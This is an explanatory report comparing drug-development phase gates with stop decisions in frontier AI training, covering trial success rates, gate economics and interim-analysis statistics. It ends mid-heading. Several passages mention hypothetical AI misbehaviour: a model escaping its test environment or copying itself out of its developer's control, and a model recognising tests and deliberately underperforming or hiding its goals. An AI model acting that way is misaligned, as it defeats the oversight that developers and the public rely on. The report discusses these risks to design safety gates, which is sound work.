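# Go or stop decisions in frontier AI training, compared with drug development

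## How a drug and a frontier model are developed, and where each can be stopped

Drug companies develop medicines in stages, and after each stage someone decides whether the candidate goes on to the next. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, now face similar decisions. During training, a model may show a dangerous ability or behave in ways its developer did not intend, and the developer must then choose whether to continue. Drug development has decades of practice with such choices and a regulator that can refuse permission, while AI development has far less experience and far less regulatory control. How much AI developers can borrow from drug development depends on how each product is made, what its makers know during the process, and who could be hurt if they continue.

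In this report, a *gate* is a planned point where a project may continue only if someone with authority decides it meets stated conditions. A *sponsor* is the company or institution that runs and pays for a clinical trial.

### From the laboratory to approval

Work on a new drug begins with laboratory and animal tests, the preclinical stage. The aim is to gather enough data to judge whether going further is reasonably safe, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this stage lasts about 31 months and assumes that 68% of candidates get through it. The sponsor then sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The FDA has 30 days to let the trials begin or to impose a clinical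 hold, which delays or stops them.

Phase I is the first test in people. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for the public, describes 20 to 100 participants, usually healthy volunteers, in whom researchers look for side effects as the dose rises. The main exception is cancer drugs, which are first tested in cancer patients. Phase II tests the drug in as many as several hundred people with the disease. It provides more safety data and early evidence of whether the drug works, but it is too small to determine whether it does. Phase III is designed to determine that, with 300 to 3,000 participants over one to four years, and is also large enough to reveal some of the rarer side effects.

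If the results hold up, the sponsor applies for approval and FDA reviewers judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency long expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one would normally be enough, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA may still ask for two trials and more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on the basis of one, according to BioPharma Dive.

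Most drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. The figures that people in the industry quote most often cover 2011 to 2020: about 52% of programmes passed Phase I, 29% passed Phase II, 58% passed Phase III and 91% won approval after applying, or roughly 8% from start to finish. A newer edition of the series shows a lower overall success rate. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, counting each pairing of a drug with a disease as one programme. The pass rates, in the same order, were 47.3%, 28.0%, 55.0% and 91.8%, or 6.7% overall. At those rates, of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase I, about 473 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III, 73 reach the regulator and 67 are approved.

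Success rates differ widely by disease, at 19.1% overall for blood diseases and 4.7% for cancer. The Phase I rate also fell from above 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% by 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the drop partly to companies enrolling patients earlier and looking for signs of benefit in what used to be a pure safety test, so that they drop weak candidates sooner. The FDA's guide still gives about 70%, 33% and 25–30% for the three phases, but it doesn't name a dataset, and those figures are best not relied on. There is little doubt that most candidates fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled published failure rates going back to 1963 and found an average of about 91% for the 2010s, close to the level of the 1960s.

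The median time for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive for Applied Clinical Trials, gives 8.9 years for 2024 and attributes much of the delay to gaps between trials. Late portfolio decisions are one cause of those gaps. The gaps waste time, but they also give a drug programme periods when nobody is taking a new dose and people can think.

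However, the stages overlap more than their numbering suggests. In Sertkaya and colleagues' model, Phase I lasts almost 28 months on average, but Phase II begins less than 17 months after Phase I starts. Sponsors often decide to continue while results are still coming in.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model is an enormous file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text and computer code, and picks up a wide range of knowledge and skill as a by-product. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or finding information with a web browser, and the training process adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. Pretraining mostly determines what the model knows. RL gives developers their first proper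 look at how the model behaves, because it is then acting, often with tools and over long stretches.

During both stages the training software saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at that moment. Engineers need them so that a run of many weeks doesn't have to start over whenever hardware fails. Staff can also load a checkpoint and test it while the main run continues, resume training from it, or go back to an earlier one and train differently from there. Clinical research has no equivalent, because a sponsor cannot return patients to the state they were in before the first dose and try a smaller one.

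A training run saves checkpoints whether or not anyone examines them. A checkpoint is a gate only if training is not allowed to continue until someone has examined it and decided whether to go on.

The developer's staff usually start using the model for programming and research after training, or between rounds of it. This *internal use* can go on for some time before *public release*, when the developer gives customers access through an app or a paid API, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw an app but cannot recall published weights.

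The duration and cost of each of these stages are much harder to establish than for drugs, because developers do not publish stage-by-stage accounts of their frontier models. Pretraining typically occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, and RL has grown from a short finishing step into a major undertaking, but there is no reliable public figure for the current cost of either. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician with clinical trial experience, repeats a figure of $100 million for ChatGPT, but that figure is for a much earlier generation of models. AI development clearly moves faster than drug development. When OpenAI halted RL on its latest models for two weeks in 2026, it described this as slowing the pace of scaling, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.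 A pause of that length would hardly be noticeable in a ten-year clinical programme.

The same essay estimates that 50–90% of drug development spending goes on safety and quality, while AI developers spend more than 95% on training the model and only a few per cent on testing it. The AI figures rest on one old cost estimate and on what unnamed insiders said, so the exact ratio deserves little trust. The drug figure has better support. In the averages from Sertkaya and colleagues, the three phases of trials account for $117 million of the $132 million that a successful candidate costs up to approval, though the trials test benefit as well as safety. A drug company spends most of its money testing a molecule it already has, whereas most of an AI developer's spending goes into making the model it will then need to test.

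### The decision points side by side

The table lists the main points at which each kind of project can stop. The dollar amounts are running totals of the average phase costs in Sertkaya and colleagues, in 2018 dollars, for a single candidate that succeeds. They exclude failed candidates and the cost of capital. Including those, along with studies after approval, raises the average cost of one new drug to $879 million.

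| Decision point | What the developer has learned | What it has spent | Who could come to harm if it goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug: before Phase I | Effects in the laboratory and in animals | $12 million | 20 to 100 volunteers |
| Drug: after Phase I | Tolerable doses, common side effects | $19 million | Up to several hundred patients |
| Drug: after Phase II | Early signs of benefit, more on safety | $40 million | 300 to 3,000 patients |
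| Drug: after Phase III | Whether the drug helps, some rarer side effects | $129 million | Nobody new while the regulator reviews |
| Drug: regulator's decision | The regulator's judgement of all the data | $132 million | Everyone whose doctor prescribes it |
| Model: before pretraining | Results from smaller models, forecasts | Research, data, small runs, chips bought or booked | Nobody yet |
| Model: at a pretraining checkpoint | Prediction accuracy, rough test scores | The share of the run completed so far | Mainly outsiders, if someone steals the weights |
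| Model: at an RL checkpoint | Skill with tools, conduct while pursuing a score | Pretraining, plus RL so far | Outside computer systems and their users, if the model gets out of its test environment |
| Model: before internal use | Test results for the trained model | Nearly all of the training cost | Staff and company systems, then outsiders if a failure spreads |
| Model: before public release | What went wrong, or did not, in internal use | Training, testing and internal running costs | Users, and people who never chose to use it |

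The last column shows the biggest contrast. In drug development, the number of people at risk grows in known steps, and each step begins only after there is evidence from a smaller one. The people at risk are patients and volunteers who agreed to take part. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* says that drugs have little or no history of harming people who do not take them. This is generally true, though antibiotic resistance is an exception.

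Exposure to a model's risks grows in less orderly stages than exposure to a drug's. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that serious harm could come before release, and even before training ends. Thieves could take the weights of a model in internal use, or its own developers could misuse it. A capable enough model could copy itself out of the company's control, or speed up AI research beyond what people can follow. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the last two require a very capable model, but theft alone would be enough to expose people to a half-trained model without their consent.

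Under rules from August 2026, a suspected problem can lead OpenAI to pause a training run at any point, not just at a planned gate. Automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run at once, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

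### What brings a project to a halt

Lack of benefit is the most common single reason drugs fail in clinical trials, and probably accounts for a little under half of failures. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of clinical failures to biology, a category that combines lack of benefit, toxicity and the way the body handles the drug. Several of them work for organisations that oppose animal testing or sell alternatives to it, and a high biological share supports their case. A separate review, *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research*, attributes 40–50% of failures to lack of benefit alone. *Marine Prostanoids with Cytotoxic Activity from Octocoral Clavularia spp* summarises an analysis by Sun and colleagues of failures from 2010 to 2017, which attributes 30% to toxicity, 10–15% to poor drug properties and about 10% to weak commercial or strategic prospects.

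Dropping a drug also differs from stopping a trial early, because most drugs that fail do so after a trial has finished with disappointing results. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, used a language model to sort the stated reasons for 28,561 trials that ended early. About 37% stopped because they had not enrolled enough patients, only 7.6% because the drug looked ineffective or the trial futile, and 3.4% because of safety. These stated reasons may be incomplete. Trials reported as stopping for low enrolment also had weaker genetic evidence supporting the drug, and the researchers suspect that some sponsors had lost confidence.

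AI developers also drop runs when the model is learning badly, but the halts that matter here have other causes. One is that the model is too capable. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, so it required its strictest security for any work on them. Another cause is bad behaviour during training or use. A third is that safeguards have not kept up with the model's abilities. For example, a large part of the Astra work stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

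Drug regulation has a counterpart to that last case. The FDA can impose a clinical hold because the investigators lack qualifications or because the application contains too little information about the risks, and neither is a finding about the drug. There is no good counterpart to a model that works too well. A drug can be both effective and toxic, but a trial measures benefit and harm separately, and curing more patients does not make a drug more dangerous to everyone else. A model uses the same skill to find security flaws for a paying customer as it does for an attacker. A drug's sponsor also has a financial reason to stop developing a drug that is failing, while an AI developer most wants to finish the model that is most likely to trigger a halt.

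### Four decisions that share one word

News reports use "pause" or "stop" for at least four decisions, which differ in their drawbacks and how much danger they remove.

*Not starting* means that a run or trial does not begin. A clinical hold on a first application has this effect, at least for a while. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to hold its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at smaller scale had the same effect. The developer loses time and may leave chips idle, but it has no half-finished product to look after, and the new hazard does not arise.

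*Pausing* means interrupting something already under way, with the option of resuming it. This is technically easy for a training run because the latest checkpoint can be stored for a day or a year without changing. In a drug trial, the condition of patients in the middle of treatment keeps changing during a pause. OpenAI's two-week halt to RL was a pause in this sense, but the company announced it alongside the postponed run, so a reader could easily mistake the two for one measure.

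*Abandoning* a project means ending it for good. Most drug programmes end this way, as the 6.7% figure implies, and sponsors regularly announce it. There are few public examples from frontier AI, partly because outsiders don't hear about runs that a company drops quietly. The term is also less clear for models, because a developer that gives up on a run can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue the project from there, losing only a few weeks of work. The unwanted checkpoints remain dangerous for as long as someone could steal them.

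*Finishing without releasing* is a stronger safety measure for a drug than for a model. A compound shelved after Phase III affects no one, but a company can use an unreleased model internally, with access to code and computing systems. OpenAI ran into this problem in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks, and new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. Keeping the model from customers would not have prevented these failures. OpenAI paused its staff's access, then used the failures to build new tests.

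## The phase gate and what it is for

A gate needs a question, evidence that could answer it either way, a person or committee with the authority to decide, and a real possibility that the decision will be no. At the end of Phase II, for example, the question is whether a drug helps patients enough to justify a much larger trial. The evidence is the Phase II results, and the senior managers who control the budget usually decide.

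Companies have other checkpoints that resemble phase gates. A milestone marks a piece of finished work, such as enrolling the last patient or completing half of a training run, and requires no decision. In a progress review, managers hear how the work is going, and the project continues unless somebody objects. A release approval requires a decision, but only about whether customers get the product. By then a drug company has spent nearly all of its development budget, and an AI developer may have used the model internally for months.

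Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government-run AI project includes both reviews and gates. In the reviews, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set amount. At each gate, teams would need a board to vote in favor before they could start the next stage of development.

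### Keeping "no" possible

One rough sign that a gate works is that some projects fail it. A committee that has never stopped a project is probably only reviewing progress. Raleigh (2025), in *Frameworks for Decision-Making & Lessons Learned from "Failing Fast"*, reports that the biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics shut down 70% of the programmes it worked on between 2016 and 2022, for scientific, commercial and competitive reasons. That figure doesn't show that Nimbus dropped the right ones.

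Adding up scores can let a programme advance despite a failure that should stop it. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, a 2026 paper on drugs that act on a large family of cell receptors, scores each programme from 0 to 2 on five weighted axes. The maximum total is 100, and a programme with 75 or more normally advances. A programme with top marks on four axes and a zero on one that carries 25% of the weight would score 75. The framework therefore requires a check for zeros on the critical axes before the scores are added, and a single zero stops the programme. An AI developer that averaged its test results for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception would need a similar rule.

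The evidence also has to fit the question. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pfizer analysis which found that in 43% of the Phase II failures it examined, it was impossible to tell whether the trial had properly tested the drug's mechanism. A company that drops such a drug hasn't learned whether the idea behind it was wrong.

The opposite mistake is to advance a drug on a result that doesn't measure its main danger. In Phase II, bardoxolone methyl improved a standard measure of kidney function in people with diabetic kidney disease. It moved quickly into a Phase III trial with more than 2,000 patients, which ended early because of excess cardiovascular events. Later analysis suggested that the drug may have caused fluid overload and heart failure. Unwin and colleagues think detailed studies of blood flow might have predicted this, though that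 is easier to see in hindsight.

One remedy is to look for the result that would end the project. *Technology Readiness Level Roadmap for Developing Innovative Herbal Medicinal Products* calls this a "killer experiment". Researchers might check, for instance, whether the main active component can reach an effective concentration in the target tissue at a dose people can take. If it can't, they can stop and save the cost of the later work. If the project passes a well-designed experiment of this kind, they have a strong reason to continue.

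### Why a gate can pay for itself

In a hypothetical example, a drug has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it is worth 600 to the company before subtracting the cost of Phase III, which is 250. Going straight to Phase III brings in 0.3 × 600 = 180 on average and costs 250, for an average loss of 70. If the company has no other option, it should drop the drug and end up with 0.

Now add a Phase II trial that costs 40. It has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that 80% of drugs that work pass it, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that 80% of drugs that don't work fail it. With 100 such drugs, the results would be:

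| | Pass Phase II | Fail Phase II | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Drug does not work | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The company runs Phase III trials only on the 38 drugs that pass Phase II, at a cost of 38 × 250 = 9,500. The 24 that work bring in 24 × 600 = 14,400, and the 100 Phase II trials cost 4,000. That leaves 14,400 − 9,500 − 4,000 = 900, or a gain of 9 per drug. The gain is possible because a drug that passes Phase II has a 63% chance of working (24 out of 38), while one that fails has a chance of just under 10% (6 out of 62).

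All of the benefit comes from stopping the drugs that fail. If managers ran the Phase II trial and then took every drug into Phase III anyway, they would lose 110 per drug, compared with 70 if they had skipped the trial. Each drug that fails Phase II but goes on to Phase III loses 192 on average, so letting through five of the 62 failures would eliminate the whole gain. Teams often want such exceptions, partly because of what they have already spent.

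A gate isn't always worth its cost. If specificity fell from 80% to 70%, the company would lose 8.5 per drug. If the drug already had a 60% chance of working, going straight to Phase III would earn 110, while running Phase II first would earn 108. So people who are already confident in a project can be right that another test isn't worth running, if their confidence is justified and they have counted everyone's losses.

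The test also rejects six drugs that work. Raleigh names Alnylam among several companies that would have deprived patients of important advances by giving up early, but regards such cases as exceptions. Nobody can easily count the drugs that companies wrongly abandoned, so it is uncertain how much harm these mistakes do.

Real drug programmes pass trials somewhat less often than those in the example. In Chancellor's figures, 28% pass Phase II and 55% of those pass Phase III, compared with 38% and 63% in the example. With Chancellor's pass rates and the example's prices, the company would lose about 18 per drug. To avoid a loss, a drug would have to be worth more than 600 or the trials would have to cost less.

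Cheaper tests help most when they come early. Unwin and colleagues estimate that a small study of how a drug works in the body costs $2–5 million, compared with $100–300 million for a Phase III trial. They suggest that a $5 million study that prevents a $200 million failure could return forty times its cost. Many such studies will not prevent a failure, but at those prices they would break even if one in 40 did.

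### Two companies that changed how they decide

AstraZeneca rebuilt its decision-making after a period of poor results. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes the company's review of its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), AstraZeneca got more compounds into late-stage development than its competitors in that period, but its compounds failed there more often. One would expect this if the company's early gates were too easy to pass.

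From 2011 AstraZeneca organised its decisions around the 5R framework: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. Staff had to show, for example, that the drug's target mattered in the disease and that enough of the drug reached the relevant tissue. The company also tried to reward people for finding out whether a drug worked, rather than for keeping it in development. It later reported that the share of candidates getting from nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

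This is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to the gates. As *Six decades of evidence* points out, AstraZeneca also changed its target validation, patient selection, safety tests and several other things. BioCentury adds that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they provide little evidence of how well the framework would work for new biology. A company that reorganises after an unusually bad period can also expect some recovery by chance alone.

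The 2012–2016 figure also cannot follow one group of drugs from nomination to the end of Phase III, because that normally takes longer than five years. Many of the drugs that finished Phase III in those years must have entered development before the redesign. And a company can raise its success rate without producing more medicines, by nominating fewer, safer candidates.

Eli Lilly instead gave the early decisions to Chorus, a separate unit it designed in 2001. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) argues that companies should split development into an early stage for finding out the truth about a product and a later stage for trying to make it succeed. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes Chorus, which handles the early stage, as a small, independent group that takes a drug from candidate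 selection to proof of concept, the first good evidence in people that it does what it should. Other teams then run the expensive late trials, so Chorus staff can finish their job by showing that a drug does not work.

Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016) report in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* that Lilly's Chorus unit had about 40 employees and 15 to 17 projects, and spent three-quarters of its budget on outside work for its drug projects. They put its productivity at three to ten times that of Lilly's traditional model. Lilly itself claimed, according to Pharmafile, that Chorus reached decisions about 12 months earlier and at about half the industry's usual cost. By then Chorus had results for 17 molecules, six of them positive. With so few molecules, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 59%.

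*Open innovation and external sources of innovation* explains that Lilly meant Chorus for drugs with less proven targets and higher technical risk than those in the rest of the company. Those drugs should fail more often, which makes the unit's record more impressive if the productivity figures are sound. But a drug with a positive early result may still never be approved. In Schuhmacher and colleagues' figures for 2006 to 2014, Lilly as a whole spent about $10 billion on research and development per approved drug, the second-highest amount among 13 companies. This is weak evidence against Chorus, which handled a small part of Lilly's work, but it shows that getting early answers faster is not enough to make a company productive.

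The two cases support moving hard questions earlier and rewarding people for answering them. They don't show which design works best, and neither company ran anything like a controlled comparison.

### Why trials stop

Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in Phases II and III that attributes 56% to lack of efficacy and 28% to safety. Changes of strategy, commercial reasons and operational problems account for the rest.

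Trials that end early have a different mix of causes. In the data from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, low enrolment was a far more common cause than bad results. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* found a similar pattern in a smaller set. Of 905 terminated trials with posted results, 68% stopped for reasons other than their own scientific data, and 39% of the 905 stopped because they enrolled patients too slowly.

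Business decisions mattered more in a Chinese sample of 312 discontinued drug trials. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* attributes 26.9% of the discontinuations to commercial or strategic decisions, 22.4% to futility or lack of efficacy, and only 11.2% to poor recruitment. Ninety of the trials later restarted, so counts of discontinued trials include some that were only paused.

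When scientific results do stop trials, the reasons broadly match what each phase is for. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that safety problems were relatively more common as a reason for stopping in Phase I, and disappointing results in Phases II and III. In AstraZeneca's review of 142 projects, summarised by Schuhmacher and colleagues, safety was the main problem up to Phase I and lack of efficacy was the main problem after it.

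A comparison with trials stopped by COVID-19 supports the suspicion that some sponsors cite low enrolment when they have really lost faith in a drug. Trials stopped for low enrolment or business reasons had weaker genetic evidence behind them. Trials stopped by COVID-19 did not, as one would expect if the pandemic interrupted good and bad ideas alike. AI developers could hide doubts in the same way, for instance by blaming a cancelled run on a shortage of chips. A written record of the evidence and the decision at each gate would make that harder.

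### Gates along a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four kinds of gate: before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and whenever the model is about to receive more access to systems, data or computing resources. At each gate, the technical team would present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of its board agreed.

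This is stricter than the start of a drug trial in one respect. A sponsor may begin a trial if the FDA stays silent, but under this proposal the project may not proceed if the board is silent or divided. The project would also have to stop if nobody yet knew how to make a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers will be able to make watertight safety cases for very advanced models before they can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely.

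*Before pretraining*, there is no model to test, so the new evidence consists of results from smaller runs, forecasts based on them and experience with the previous model. Since abilities can emerge unexpectedly, the useful question is whether the developer could protect and control the model if it turned out much more capable than forecast. Stopping at this stage saves the most, because the developer avoids the computing cost of the run, apart from any chips that sit idle, and creates no new weights that could be stolen.

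*Before RL*, staff can test the real model for the first time, including what it knows about dangerous subjects. They still know little about how it will behave on long tasks, because it learns to carry them out during RL. A short RL run on a copy of the checkpoint could preview that behavior at a fraction of the full cost. Stopping here saves the rest of the RL budget and keeps the model from gaining those skills, but the developer has already spent the pretraining money and must guard the weights.

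At the gate *before internal use*, the developer has the most test results, but stopping saves the least money. A "no" protects the company's own code and computers, and the people outside who depend on them. The tests may be misleading, though. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly or hide its goals. A drug cannot do that, so drug trials offer no ready-made solution. The developer can reduce the risk by approving a few low-stakes uses first, much as Phase I starts with a small number of volunteers.

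*Before the model is used for AI research*, the developer should have records of what it did in that limited use. These records are valuable because they come from ordinary work instead of a test, and internal use revealed the failures that OpenAI's tests had missed in July 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal covers this decision by letting the board approve internal use for some purposes and not others. The decision should have its own gate because a model that speeds up AI research could help to produce successors faster than people can check them. Refusing permission means giving up that speed, and a refusal is hard to enforce because some work, such as fixing a bug in training software, is both everyday programming and AI research.

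The share of AI models that are unsafe to continue with is unknown, but it may be far lower than the 70% of drugs that deserved to fail in the worked example. That difference would affect all four gates. Suppose 2% of models are unsafe and the test is as accurate as the Phase II trial. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch 16 of the 20 unsafe ones and wrongly stop 196 of the 980 safe ones. That is about 12 false alarms for every unsafe model caught, and a developer that keeps halting safe runs may start to ignore the results.

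The gate could still be worth having. If each test costs 1 and each halt costs 10, testing 1,000 models and halting 212 of them costs 1,000 + 212 × 10 = 3,120. The gate is worthwhile if each of the 16 dangerous cases would otherwise have caused at least 195 in harm, or about 20 times the cost of a halt. The harm from losing control of a very capable model would easily exceed that, while the harm from a minor fault in its behaviour might not. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, however, so a worthwhile gate could look like a waste of money if the developer counts only its own losses. Saved checkpoints improve the balance, because a developer can halt briefly when a cheap test gives a warning, then run a slower, more accurate test before deciding whether to stop for longer.

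## Stopping a trial early for futility, harm or success

Most gates in drug development fall between trials, but a large Phase III trial can run for years, and the result may be fairly clear long before the end. Sponsors therefore plan *interim analyses*, which compare the treatment groups while the trial is under way. A sponsor can stop the trial early for *success* if the drug is already clearly better than the placebo, for *futility* if the trial is unlikely to reach its goal, or for *harm* if the drug is causing, or is likely to cause, unacceptable harm.

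### Why repeated looks need special rules

Even if a drug does nothing, chance will make the treated patients do somewhat better or worse than the control group. Statisticians express this difference as a Z score, the observed difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. If the drug does nothing, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of trials. Researchers conventionally accept that 5% as a trial's false-positive rate.

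The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single look at the end of the trial, and each interim look adds another chance of a false positive. If a sponsor looks at equal intervals and stops as soon as Z passes 1.96 in either direction, the rate is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% chance of at least one false positive in five separate trials, because each look reuses the earlier data. But the rate approaches 100% as the number of looks grows, so a sponsor that kept adding patients and looking would eventually get a "significant" result for any drug.

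FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) describes two further drawbacks of stopping early for success. A trial is most likely to stop when its results are unusually good, so the estimated benefit tends to be too high. The sponsor also learns less about side effects and how the drug works in particular groups of patients. For some products, such as preventive vaccines, the need for enough safety data limits how early anyone should check for success, and may mean they shouldn't check early at all.

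### Spending the false-positive rate

The usual remedy is a *group sequential design*, in which the sponsor fixes a boundary for each look before the trial begins. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 that every look should have the same boundary, higher than 1.96. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 that the boundary should start very high and fall as data accumulate. With five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, Z must reach these values:

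| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. A trial that finishes with a Z of 2.2 fails under Pocock's boundary but succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary also suits a confirmatory trial better, because a result from a fifth of the patients should have to be extraordinary before anyone acts on it. The boundary at that point is a Z of 4.56, which a useless drug would reach in either direction about once in 200,000 trials.

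Both designs assume that the sponsor knows in advance how many looks there will be and when. In practice, patients enrol at unpredictable rates and committees meet when their members are free. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this in 1983 with *error spending*, in which the sponsor specifies how much of the 5% the trial may use by the time it has collected any given share of the data. If the committee meets when 57% of the data are in, the statistician calculates the boundary for 57%.

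Halfway through a trial, a spending plan modelled on O'Brien and Fleming has used only about 0.3 of the 5 percentage points, so Z must reach 2.96 for the trial to stop. A plan modelled on Pocock has used 3.1 points, so Z need only reach 2.16. Under either plan, the timing of the looks can vary, but it must not depend on the results. If a sponsor called an extra meeting because it saw a promising trend, the guarantee would no longer hold.

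Stopping a trial early at the first of those boundaries can also exaggerate the drug's benefit. Suppose the drug is exactly as good as the sponsor hoped, and the trial is large enough to have a 90% chance of success. If the trial stops halfway with a Z of 2.96 or more, it will overestimate the benefit by at least 29%. Statisticians can correct for this afterwards, and under E20, sponsors should plan the correction before the trial starts.

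E20 is not yet in force. It is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. ICH members endorsed the draft in June 2025, and as of May 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft "not for implementation". In June 2026 ICH adopted an annex to its rules on running trials, but Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, did not list E20 among the adopted or advancing guidelines. The final US guidance is still the FDA's *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019). Neither document binds sponsors, who can use another method if it meets the legal requirements.

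### The assumption inside a futility rule

A success boundary depends only on the data so far and the plan for later looks. A futility rule has to forecast results that nobody has seen. The most common tool is *conditional power*, the probability, given the data so far and an assumed effect, that the trial will end in a statistically significant result:

Conditional power = 1 − Φ((1.96 − B − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t))

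Here *t* is the share of the information collected so far, and *B*, which equals Z√t, is the trial's progress so far towards its final Z. θ is the final Z that the trial would reach on average if the drug had the assumed effect. The remaining patients should therefore add θ(1 − t) on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − t). Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the remaining distance to 1.96 into a probability.

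In a half-finished trial with a Z of 0.5, the treated patients are doing slightly better than the others, but chance could easily explain the difference. B is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.35. The remaining step is to choose θ.

One option is to assume that the current trend will continue. Then θ is 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71, so the second half should add another 0.35. The trial would finish at 0.71 on average, far short of 1.96, and conditional power is about 4%.

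The other common option is to keep the effect the sponsor assumed when designing the trial. For a trial with a 90% chance of success, θ is 3.24, so the second half should add 1.62. The trial would then finish at 1.97 on average, which gives a conditional power of about 51%.

The patients and results are the same in both calculations, yet one suggests that the trial is nearly hopeless and the other that it has an even chance. Suppose the sponsor stops whenever conditional power at the halfway point is below 20%. The choice of θ then has these effects:

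| Assumed effect for the remaining patients | Trial stops if Z is below | Chance of stopping if the drug is useless | Chance of stopping if the drug is as good as hoped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9% |
| Original design assumption | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |

If the sponsor uses the design assumption, the trial stops only if the treated patients are doing worse than those on placebo, so most trials of useless drugs carry on to the end. If it uses the current trend, it stops far more of those trials but also about one in eleven trials of a good drug, though some of those would have missed significance anyway. Either choice is defensible, but using the trend means treating a noisy halfway estimate as the truth, and using the design assumption means ignoring the trial's data on the size of the effect. Some statisticians instead average over a range of plausible effects, but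 they still have to choose the range.

The rule "stop if conditional power is below 20%" is incomplete unless the sponsor also writes down the assumed treatment effect before it sees any results. Otherwise, people can choose the assumption afterwards to get the decision they want, whether that is to continue the trial or to free its money for another project.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule can be *binding* or *non-binding*, which affects the test at the end of the trial. With a 5% false-positive rate, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of being wrongly found to help and a 2.5% chance of being wrongly found to harm. A futility rule lowers the first chance, because it ends some trials that would otherwise have reached significance by luck. With a binding rule, the statistician offsets this reduction by making the final test easier to pass.

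In the example above, a binding rule based on the current trend would let the sponsor lower the final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.86. The chance of a false claim of benefit would stay at 2.5% only if the sponsor always stopped when the rule required it. If the sponsor ignored the rule but kept the lower threshold, the chance would rise to about 3.1%.

With a non-binding rule, the threshold for success stays at 1.96, as if there were no futility rule. The sponsor can continue past the futility line without raising the false-positive rate, but the final test is slightly harder to pass than under a binding rule. The FDA draft generally recommends this approach because a futility decision may depend on safety data or other measures of benefit that no formula covers.

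That flexibility is useful, but a sponsor can also override a non-binding rule for bad reasons. The statistics still protect future patients from a false claim about the drug, but patients in the trial may go through months of pointless treatment and the company may waste its money. A sponsor that wants to limit such overrides can list in advance the kinds of evidence that would justify continuing, and record its reasons if it continues.

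### Why less evidence is needed to stop for harm

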